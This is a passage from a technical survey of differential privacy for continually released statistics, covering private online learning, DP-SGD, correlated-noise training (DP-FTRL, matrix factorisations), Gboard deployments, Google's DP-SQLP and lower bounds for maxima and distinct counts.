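The earlier algorithms force switches at the same rate however well the current expert is doing, which uses up the privacy budget even when there is little reason to switch. Li and Ye's algorithm instead waits until a noisy test indicates that the current expert has accumulated enough loss. It then decides at random whether to make a new choice, with a higher probability if the loss is larger. This decision depends on the data, but changing one loss has only a small effect on a large accumulated total. The number of new choices grows with ηL* instead of T, which allows a higher learning rate.

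The privacy proof treats the noisy tests, the random decisions and the new choices as three interleaved mechanisms, and adds up their privacy losses using Vadhan and Wang's theorem on concurrent composition. Because L* is unknown in advance, the learner starts with a low guess and doubles it whenever another private test indicates that it is too low.

When L* is close to T, the bound is slightly worse than earlier ones for some parameter values. Its constants are also large. At ε = 1 and a million rounds, the proof for pure privacy uses a learning rate of at most about 1/70,000. With ten experts, this alone puts the regret bound at about 160,000.

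The improvement is impossible against an opponent that reacts to the learner's choices. Li and Ye's lower bound of √T / (ε log T) holds even if some expert never makes a mistake.

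## How are noisy running sums used to train machine-learning models?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in many small steps. Each step uses a gradient, which lists how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the model's loss on some training examples. If the learning rate η stays the same, the parameters after t steps are

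θ_t = θ₀ − η · (g₁ + … + g_t).

As in online learning, the parameters depend on the data only through running sums of gradients, so noisy sums are enough to train a model privately. A small language model for a phone keyboard can have several million parameters, and each one needs its own running sum.

### Private gradient descent

The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent or DP-SGD, adds fresh noise at every step:

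1. Take a batch of training examples and calculate the gradient for each one.
2. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, shrink it to that length without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add independent Gaussian noise to every component of the total.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters in the opposite direction.

Clipping to a limit of 1, for example, shrinks the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). Without clipping, a single unusual example could change the total by any amount. Adding or removing a clipped example changes the total by a vector of length at most 1, so noise with standard deviation σ makes each step μ-GDP with μ = 1/σ. Each gradient depends on the noisy parameters from earlier steps, so adaptive composition gives the total privacy loss.

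DP-SGD uses the simple method of adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of a stream, so after T steps the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√T.

### Amplification by sampling

DP-SGD needs much less noise if it chooses its batches at random. Suppose each example joins a batch with probability q, independently of the others, and an attacker can't see which examples joined. Let P be the output distribution of one step if a particular example joins, and P′ the distribution if it doesn't. With that example in the dataset, the output distribution is (1 − q)P′ + qP. If the step is ε-private for the examples in the batch, P is at most e^ε · P′, so

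(1 − q)P′ + qP ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P′.

The step's privacy parameter therefore falls from ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), which is 0.017 when ε = 1 and q = 0.01. This effect is called privacy amplification by sampling.

Suppose training takes 1,000 steps with a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. If each example belongs to one fixed batch, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.2 at each step and 133 in the final sum. If examples instead join each batch with probability 0.001, each example still takes part once on average, but the noise in the final sum has a standard deviation of about 22.

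Many programs make the accounting error described earlier. They shuffle the data and work through it in order, but report the ε for independent sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) found substantial gaps between the guarantees for the two methods, so the reported ε can be too low. Choquette-Choo, McMahan and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* that their DP-SGD baselines have this error, which they kept to match earlier work.

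### Why phones can't be sampled

Proper sampling is even harder when the data stays on people's phones. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back the change, and the server adds up the changes. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses this method to train models that suggest the next word.

Keeping the text on the phone does not make it private. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked federated training of the type of next-word model that Gboard uses, and recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed. Adding noise on the phone did not stop their attack.

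The server also can't choose phones at random from the whole population. According to McMahan, Xu and Zhang's *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024), phones take part only under conditions such as being idle, charging and connected to an unmetered network. Which phones are available therefore depends on people's habits and the time of day. *Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* (2020) describes these constraints as incompatible with schemes in which every phone joins each round with a fixed probability.

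### Noise that cancels between steps

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DP-FTRL, which does not need sampling. The name refers to follow-the-regularised-leader, the online learning method from the previous section. DP-FTRL uses the binary tree mechanism to add noise to the running sums of gradients.

The tree adds noise b_t to the running sum at step t. In ordinary gradient descent, the sum already contains b_(t−1) from the previous step, so the noise added to the new gradient must be b_t − b_(t−1). The table shows the first three steps, where z[1], z[1–2] and z[3] are the tree's noise on those intervals, with example values of 3, −1 and 2.

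| Step | Noise in the running sum | Noise added at this step | Example: added | Example: in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z[1] | z[1] | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | z[1–2] | z[1–2] − z[1] | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | z[1–2] + z[3] | z[3] | 2 | 1 |

Step 2 replaces the first draw with a new one. If DP-SGD had added the same three draws independently, the noise in the sum would have been 3, then 2, then 4. At step 4, the tree replaces both remaining draws with the noise for [1–4].

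The tree needs larger noise draws than DP-SGD without sampling. But if each example is used only once, the tree's privacy guarantee holds for any order of the data, even one the attacker knows.

Cancellation makes individual gradients less accurate but their running sums more accurate. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* illustrates this with 40 steps of gradient descent on a simple two-dimensional problem, using an optimised form of correlated noise instead of the tree. In one run, the root-mean-square error in the individual gradients was 1.70 with correlated noise and 1.10 with independent noise that gave the same privacy guarantee. The error in the running sums was 2.34 with correlated noise and 6.02 with independent noise.

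Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues compared DP-FTRL with DP-SGD on three image-recognition datasets (MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-10) and on predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts. DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD run without sampling. When DP-SGD used sampling and both methods used the same amount of computation, DP-SGD was more accurate at small ε and DP-FTRL at large ε. With more computation, DP-FTRL could match DP-SGD's accuracy at small ε.

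### Replacing the tree

Training can also use the factorisations described earlier, which add less noise than the tree. One simple scheme draws z_t at step t and subtracts a fraction λ of the previous draw, so the gradient receives noise of z_t − λz_(t−1). The noise in the running sum is then

z_t + (1 − λ)(z₁ + … + z_(t−1)).

A larger λ cancels more of the old noise, but each draw must be larger to give the same privacy guarantee. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* shows that λ = 1 − 1/√T is close to the best choice and reduces the variance in the final sum from order T to order √T. For 1,000 steps, the final sum's standard deviation is about 5.7 times that of a single private release, compared with 32 times for independent noise without sampling and 3.3 times for the square-root factorisation.

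*DP-λCGD* (2026) uses this scheme without storing the previous noise. The noise comes from a pseudo-random sequence, so the program can save its place in the sequence and regenerate the previous noise when it needs to subtract it. The method is more accurate than DP-SGD and nearly as fast.

McMahan and colleagues measured how much factorisations improve on the tree in the Stack Overflow task. Each training run had 2,052 steps and used each person's data up to six times. The accuracy columns give the share of next words the model predicted correctly, and the noise column gives the root-mean-square noise in the running sums at a fixed privacy level.

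| Noise | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, averaging several estimates | 22.54% | 24.47% | 14.98 |
| Buffered Toeplitz, optimised for one use | 22.40% | 24.63% | 11.40 |
| Buffered Toeplitz, optimised for six uses | 23.13% | 24.87% | 10.79 |
| Banded matrix | 23.21% | 24.86% | 10.21 |

The best factorisations reduced the noise by about 30% but raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The comparison is biased in the tree's favour, because it uses a lower bound on the tree's sensitivity and a version of Honaker's averaging that has no memory-efficient implementation. Less noise also did not always mean higher accuracy, since the method in the second row has less noise than the tree but is slightly less accurate at ε = 2.

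Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared a model trained using an optimised factorisation with a non-private model on the same task. At ε = 8.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the private model's accuracy was within a relative 2% of the non-private model's. Each training step used data from 1,000 people, compared with about 100 in most earlier work. Larger batches help because the same noise is divided among more gradients.

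### When training uses the same data several times

Models usually train on the same data in several passes, called epochs. One person's data then affects several gradients and can change each one by as much as the clipping limit allows.

Suppose a tree covers four steps, and one example contributes to steps 1 and 3. The interval sums for [1], [3], [1–2] and [3–4] can each change by 1, but the sum for [1–4] contains both contributions and can change by 2. The L2 sensitivity is therefore

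√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 2²) = √8 ≈ 2.83.

A single contribution has a sensitivity of √3. Treating the two contributions as separate would give √3 · √2 = √6, which is too small because it ignores their overlap in the longest interval. If the example contributes to steps 1 and 2 instead, the two contributions also overlap in [1–2], and the sensitivity rises to √10.

This calculation is easy to get wrong. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues corrected their analysis of repeated passes in December 2021. Starting a new tree for each pass simplifies the calculation because an example's contributions then never share an interval, but the running sum must include the noise of every completed tree.

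For a general factorisation LR = A, an example affects the noisy values through the columns of R for the steps in which it takes part. Its k contributions have k times the sensitivity of one if those columns point in the same direction, but only √k times if they are at right angles. For six passes, the factor is 6 in the first case and about 2.4 in the second.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues optimised the matrices for a fixed schedule. They shuffled the data once and kept the same order in every pass, so an example's contributions were always the same number of steps apart. In their Stack Overflow matrix, the columns for any two steps that could use the same person's data were orthogonal.

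They also showed that calculating the sensitivity is NP-hard for some matrices and schedules. The calculation is manageable if no two columns of R have a negative dot product, because the worst case then occurs when all of an example's gradients are equal. With one pass every 342 steps, there are only 342 schedules to check.

Phones can't keep to an exact schedule, but each one can use a timer that stops it from taking part again for, say, three days. The sensitivity then depends on the smallest number of training steps between two contributions from the same phone. Google knows this gap only after training ends, so it has to estimate it beforehand. McMahan and colleagues found that the banded method quickly loses accuracy if the gap is shorter than expected. With buffered Toeplitz matrices, accuracy depends less on the estimate, and they need only about four stored values per parameter,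 compared with hundreds for a typical banded matrix.

### Models that people use

According to Choquette-Choo and colleagues, DP-FTRL made it possible to train the first known production model with a proven differential privacy guarantee for user data. Google then used the method much more widely in Gboard. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that Google had trained and launched more than twenty language models with ρ-zCDP guarantees, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. By then, all of Gboard's next-word prediction neural networks had such guarantees, and Google required them for all future neural language models in the app.

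At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values of ρ correspond to ε of about 4 to 14. These guarantees are weaker than those in most of the examples so far, where ε is around 1, but they are user-level guarantees, which cover everything one phone contributes to a model's training.

McMahan and colleagues report that replacing the tree with a banded matrix strengthened one production model's privacy guarantee, lowering ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this lowers ε from about 6.7 to 4.4. Google still used the tree more often because the banded method needed more memory and an estimate of the gap between contributions. In tests on four production language-model tasks, buffered Toeplitz noise clearly outperformed the tree and avoided most of these difficulties.

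The server adds the noise after it combines the phones' updates, so the privacy guarantee covers the trained model but not what the server receives. For two of the Gboard models, Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total of many updates. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues expected later systems to rely more on trusted execution environments, which isolate a computation from the rest of a server.

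Other companies also train models with differential privacy. In June 2025, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* described deployments "at a global scale by companies such as Google and Apple" but did not give the deployments' privacy levels.

### When independent noise does better

In a data centre, where random sampling is possible, DP-SGD can be more accurate than correlated noise without sampling. In the example with 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1, DP-SGD with sampling gives the final sum a standard deviation of about 45, compared with about 119 for the square-root factorisation. At ε = 1, the square-root factorisation is more accurate, with a standard deviation of about 14, compared with 22 for DP-SGD.

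Sampling helps most when each step has a small ε. With q = 0.001, sampling reduces a step's ε from 1 to 0.0017, almost 600 times smaller, but it reduces an ε of 10 only to about 3.1. The formula multiplies e^ε by q, and e¹⁰ is still large after being divided by 1,000.

Experiments show the same pattern. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes and repeated each setting 12 times. Classifiers trained with their factorisation were more accurate than those trained with DP-SGD at nearly every privacy level, but slightly less accurate at ε = 2. The comparison gave DP-SGD an advantage because its privacy accounting assumed sampling that did not take place. With correct accounting, the crossover might be at a smaller ε.

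Independent noise also works well with enough computation. Another standard for comparison is training on the entire dataset at every step. On the Stack Overflow task, this would take 342 times as much computation as six passes over the data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated the accuracy of this approach and found that their factorisation came close.

Training can also combine correlated noise with sampling. If R is a banded matrix with b diagonals, a gradient affects only b consecutive noisy values. Contributions at least b steps apart therefore affect separate values, which makes it possible to calculate the benefit of sampling. DP-SGD is the special case b = 1. A larger b cancels more noise but leaves fewer opportunities to sample each example, so strong privacy favours a small b. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) develops a sampling method that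 keeps an example's contributions at least b steps apart.

In every setting tested in *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML* (2024), banded noise with sampling did better than both DP-SGD with sampling and the tree mechanism without sampling. *Back to Square Roots* (2025) compared methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 9 and δ = 10⁻⁵, using sampling for all of them. After ten passes over the data, average accuracy over three runs was 44.6% for DP-SGD, 49.8% for a banded version of the square-root factorisation, and 61.8% for a version that makes the inverse of R banded instead, so that each step's noise combines only the most recent draws.

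An ε of 9 is a fairly weak guarantee, which suits correlated noise. The best choice of correlation also depends on whether the program samples. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) compared methods for 2,048 steps with eight uses of each example. An optimised banded matrix had the least noise without sampling, but with sampling and strong privacy, new factorisations had less noise than even a banded matrix optimised for sampling.

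## What happens with repeat contributors and statistics that are not sums?

Event-level privacy protects one entry of a stream, but many people contribute more than one. Continual release is also much harder for some statistics that are not sums, such as the largest of several counts. Their error can grow as a power of the stream length T instead of a power of log T.

### People who appear many times

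Suppose the flu site publishes running counts with an event-level guarantee of ε = 0.1. The table shows the guarantee that group privacy gives a visitor with m entries. For a pure mechanism, the third column shows how certain an attacker who starts at 50% can become about whether that person used the site. The last column is for a mechanism with δ = 10⁻⁶ per entry.

| Entries (m) | ε for the person | Attacker's highest certainty | δ for the person |
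|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.000006 |
| 30 | 3 | 95% | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.2 |

Protecting all m of a person's entries at the original ε requires m times as much Laplace noise. The site must also discard any entries beyond m from the same person.

*Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (Zhang, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2023) describes DP-SQLP, a Google system that keeps at most C records per person and limits the size of each record's value to L, so one person can change a total by at most CL. With L = 1, ε = 1 and a million steps, increasing C from 1 to 32 raises the standard deviation of the Laplace tree's noise from 133 to about 4,250.

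Raising the limit on each person's contributions discards less real data but adds more noise. In a test of limits from 1 to 50, DP-SQLP published the most categories with a limit of about 5, but its total error was smallest at about 25. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with a limit that 99% of people stay within, then adjusting it through tests.

A single contribution can change many entries by shifting them in time. Suppose a testing centre sees one person per time step. If someone joins the queue, everyone behind them, up to the next gap, is seen one step later. The usual definition of neighbouring streams doesn't cover this change. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* proves that, to protect against such shifts, counters with data-independent noise need an error of at least order T^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. It also gives a different type of counter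 whose error still grows only as a power of log T.

### A system for large streams

DP-SQLP counts records by category, such as views of each web page, without needing a list of categories in advance. Publishing a page's address could itself reveal that someone visited it, so the system uses a binary tree to count each page's visitors and publishes the address only when the noisy count passes a threshold. Another tree then computes the page's running total of views.

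Noise alone can push a page past the threshold when nobody is visiting it, but checking billions of pages at every update would be too slow. Instead, each time a page receives a view, the system simulates all later checks, assuming no more views arrive. It then needs to return to the page only when the simulation predicts it will pass the threshold or when someone views it again.

Zhang and colleagues compared DP-SQLP with two simpler methods at ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. One reruns a private query on all the data at every update, and the other queries each new batch separately and adds up the results. The table shows how many categories each method published.

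| Data | Updates per day | DP-SQLP | Repeated queries | Separate batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 10 million people | 100 | 28,338 | 435 | 191 |
| Synthetic, 10 million people | 1,000 | 22,280 | 0 | 0 |
| Reddit posts | 100 | 1,473 | 32 | 63 |
| Reddit posts | 1,000 | 1,181 | 9 | 3 |

With 100 updates on the synthetic data, DP-SQLP's largest error was 1,391, compared with 18,077 for the better of the other two methods. On the Reddit data, its largest error was about 102,000, only slightly below the 104,000 for separate batches. This is probably because each person was limited to 17 posts, and reducing the noise does not recover the posts discarded above that limit.

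Google Shopping used DP-SQLP to help decide which product pages to check for new prices. The system counted at most one view per person per day, with ε = 1 for the counts and an additional privacy loss for selecting the pages. The published pages covered 59% of all views, and the counts had a relative error of about 11%. Coverage was 99.9% for pages with about 60 views an hour and 75% for pages with about one view an hour. Google Trends uses the selection step to choose which search queries it can show, with ε = 2 for each combination of person and query.

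These guarantees are stronger than event-level privacy, but their ε values still add up across days and queries. Under basic composition, someone who views products on 30 days has a total ε of 30 from the Shopping counts alone. Someone who searches for 100 different queries has a total ε of 200 from Trends.

### Protection that weakens with age

Renewing privacy budgets regularly lets the total privacy loss keep growing, as in the Apple example from the section on the tree. In *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, Andersson, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) looked for counters whose privacy loss grows more slowly. Under their definition, an entry that is d steps old has a privacy loss of at most g(d) · ε, where g is a function that never decreases. This suits data that becomes less sensitive over time, such as records of website visits.

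The simplest counter of this kind adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to every count, so an entry's privacy loss grows in proportion to its age. At ε = 0.1, the loss reaches 100 after 1,000 steps.

A better counter adds noise in much the same way as the pan-private counter described earlier, so small shifts in the noise of a few intervals can hide a change in one entry. If the entry is d steps old, covering the steps since then takes at most two intervals of each length, so the privacy loss is at most

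(2 log₂(d + 1) + 2) · ε.

At ε = 0.1, this is 0.2 for the newest entry, 2.2 after 1,000 steps and 4.2 after a million.

After about a million steps, the noise in the count has a standard deviation of about 63. An ordinary Laplace tree with that much noise at its worst step would guarantee ε = 2.1 for every entry, whatever its age. The new counter therefore protects an entry better for about its first 700 steps and worse after that.

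For a fixed ε, its maximum error grows as log T, which is less than the log² T that Bairaktari and colleagues proved necessary when protection never weakens. Andersson and colleagues also proved that no counter can improve on log T if recent entries keep a fixed level of protection.

### The largest of several sums

Suppose a health agency receives a stream of T patient records, each showing which of d conditions the patient has. The agency wants to publish the number of cases of the most common condition so far, or just the condition's name. One patient changes the largest count by at most 1, so publishing that count once requires only constant noise. If the agency instead publishes a name once, the condition it names may have on the order of log d fewer cases than the most common one.

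Both tasks become much harder if the agency publishes an answer after each of T records. Raskhodnikova and colleagues proved that, for a fixed ε and large enough d, the error must be of order T^(1/3) under approximate privacy and √T under pure privacy, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million records, T^(1/3) is 100 and √T is 1,000. The error of a plain running count grows only as a power of log T.

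The proof uses a continual mechanism to answer many queries about a fixed dataset of n people. It gives the mechanism their n records, followed by made-up ones:

1. Add n records that have only the first condition. That condition now has the largest count, so the mechanism's output minus n estimates how many of the original people have it.
2. Add n records that have every condition except the first. Every condition now has n extra cases.
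3. Repeat both steps for each of the other conditions, subtracting all the extra cases from the output.

For example, suppose that among three people, 2 have the first condition, none have the second and 3 have the third. Step 1 raises the first count to 5, and subtracting the 3 added cases gives the original 2. Step 2 raises the second count to 3 and the third to 6. Three records with only the second condition then raise its count to 6, and subtracting the 6 cases added to it so far gives an estimate of 0.

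The made-up records don't depend on the dataset, so each person still affects only one stream entry, and the mechanism's privacy guarantee covers all d estimates. But by the lower bound discussed under advanced composition, privately estimating d attributes of a fixed dataset requires error of order at least √d. This bound holds for a dataset of about n = √d people. The stream length T is then about 2dn, which is of order d^1.5, so the error is of order at least T^(1/3). Under pure privacy, the error is of order at least d for a dataset of about d people, so T is of order d² and the error is of order at least √T.

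Raskhodnikova and colleagues prove the result for naming the largest sum by dividing the conditions into groups. They raise the counts of one group at a time, so the mechanism must find the most common condition in each group.

Simple methods match these bounds up to logarithmic factors. With a million records, the agency can recompute the largest count every 100 steps and repeat the old answer in between. Advanced composition over 10,000 releases requires noise of order √10,000 = 100, and the repeated answer misses at most 99 records. If there are few conditions, running a tree for each condition gives a smaller error, of order √d times a power of log T. The T^(1/3) bound therefore applies only when d is at least about T^(2/3), or 10,000 conditions for a million records.

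Allowing a relative error avoids most of this added error. In the proof, the made-up records raise the counts to about nd, so an error of even 10% would hide the original data. *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2026) gives a mechanism that keeps the same answer until a private test indicates that it is too far off. If the largest count grows by about 10% between updates, a million records require at most about 145 updates. For a fixed relative error, the remaining error grows only as a power of log d and log T.

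The same approach can name the least common condition, but only if the stream is fixed in advance. An opponent who can react to the mechanism's answers waits until it names a condition with no cases, then adds cases of that condition, forcing it to find another. Li and colleagues proved that allowing a relative error barely helps against such an opponent.

### Counting distinct items

A university might track how many students belong to at least one club. If students join clubs but never leave them, each student raises the count only once. The university can then feed the count's increments into a binary tree, and changing one entry of the original stream affects at most two increments.

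If students can also leave, one entry can affect the whole sequence of counts. Suppose a student alternately joins and leaves, so the count goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If we delete the first joining, the remaining joinings never outnumber the departures, so the count stays at 0.

*Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model with Differential Privacy* (Jain, Kalemaj and colleagues, 2023) proves that the error must be at least of order T^(1/4) under event-level privacy. If the guarantee covers all of a student's entries, the bound rises to about T^(1/3). For a million entries, T^(1/4) is about 32 and T^(1/3) is 100. Recomputing the count at regular intervals gives an error of about T^(1/3) in both cases.

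The event-level proof also uses a stream to encode many questions about a fixed dataset. The stream inserts the dataset's items and then a second set of items, and the number of distinct items shows how much the two sets overlap. The stream then removes the second set before the next question. Accurate answers to enough of these questions would let an attacker reconstruct the dataset.

The error is much smaller if items rarely come and go. If each item switches between present and absent at most w times, the error is of order √w times a power of log T. Within each tree interval, an item's arrivals and departures cancel except for at most one, so removing the item changes the interval's sum by at most 1. At most about w sums change at each level, so the L2 sensitivity grows with √w. The mechanism doesn't require w as an input. It starts with an estimate and doubles it when a private test finds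 too many items that switch more often than the estimate allows.

*Skirting Additive Error Barriers for Private Turnstile Streams* (Aamand, Chen and Silwal, 2026) replaces the power of T in the additive error with powers of log T by allowing the estimate to be off by a multiplicative factor as well. Under event-level privacy, if no item's removals ever outnumber its insertions, both the factor and the additive error are of order log² T. For a million entries, log² T is about 400, so the result improves the growth rate but does not give a practical estimate.

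### Streams with few events or few changes

Many streams are much easier than the worst case. Cohen and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which needs to update each video's view count frequently to notice surges, even though most videos get few views. The private partitioning method described earlier, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, suits such streams because its error is of order log T + log² n for n events and a fixed ε.

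The log T term comes from having to publish without seeing the rest of the stream. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues consider an alarm that must go off by the time the count reaches k, but not while it is below k/2. If k is at most ½ log T, no mechanism with ε = 0.1 and a small enough δ can meet both conditions with 99% probability.

A mechanism that sees the whole stream first can have lower error under approximate privacy. Its error grows roughly as log* T times a power of log n, where log* T is the number of times one must take logarithms to bring T down to 1 or less. For a million steps, log* T is 5. Waiting until the end can improve the error's growth rate for sparse streams, unlike the dense streams in the log² T lower bound.

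Under pure privacy, using a separate partition for each of d counts would add about d · log T to the error. *Differentially Private Data Structures under Continual Observation for Histograms and Related Queries* (Henzinger, Sricharan and Steiner, 2023) uses one partition for all of them, which reduces this term to log T. For 100 counts and a million steps, the term falls from about 2,000 to 20, ignoring constants. Another term of order d · log² c remains, where c is the largest value of the published statistic. If the agency publishes only the median count, c is the largest value the median reaches, which may be far below the largest count.

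The 2025 version of this work, *Differentially Private Continual Release of Histograms and Related Queries*, also covers streams that rarely change, even if they contain many events. For a single running sum, the error is of order log² K + log T, where K is the number of times two consecutive entries differ. A stream of a million entries that is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second has n = 500,000 events but only K = 1 change, so log² n is about 360 while log² K is 0. The method also allows entries of −1, which the 2015 method does not.
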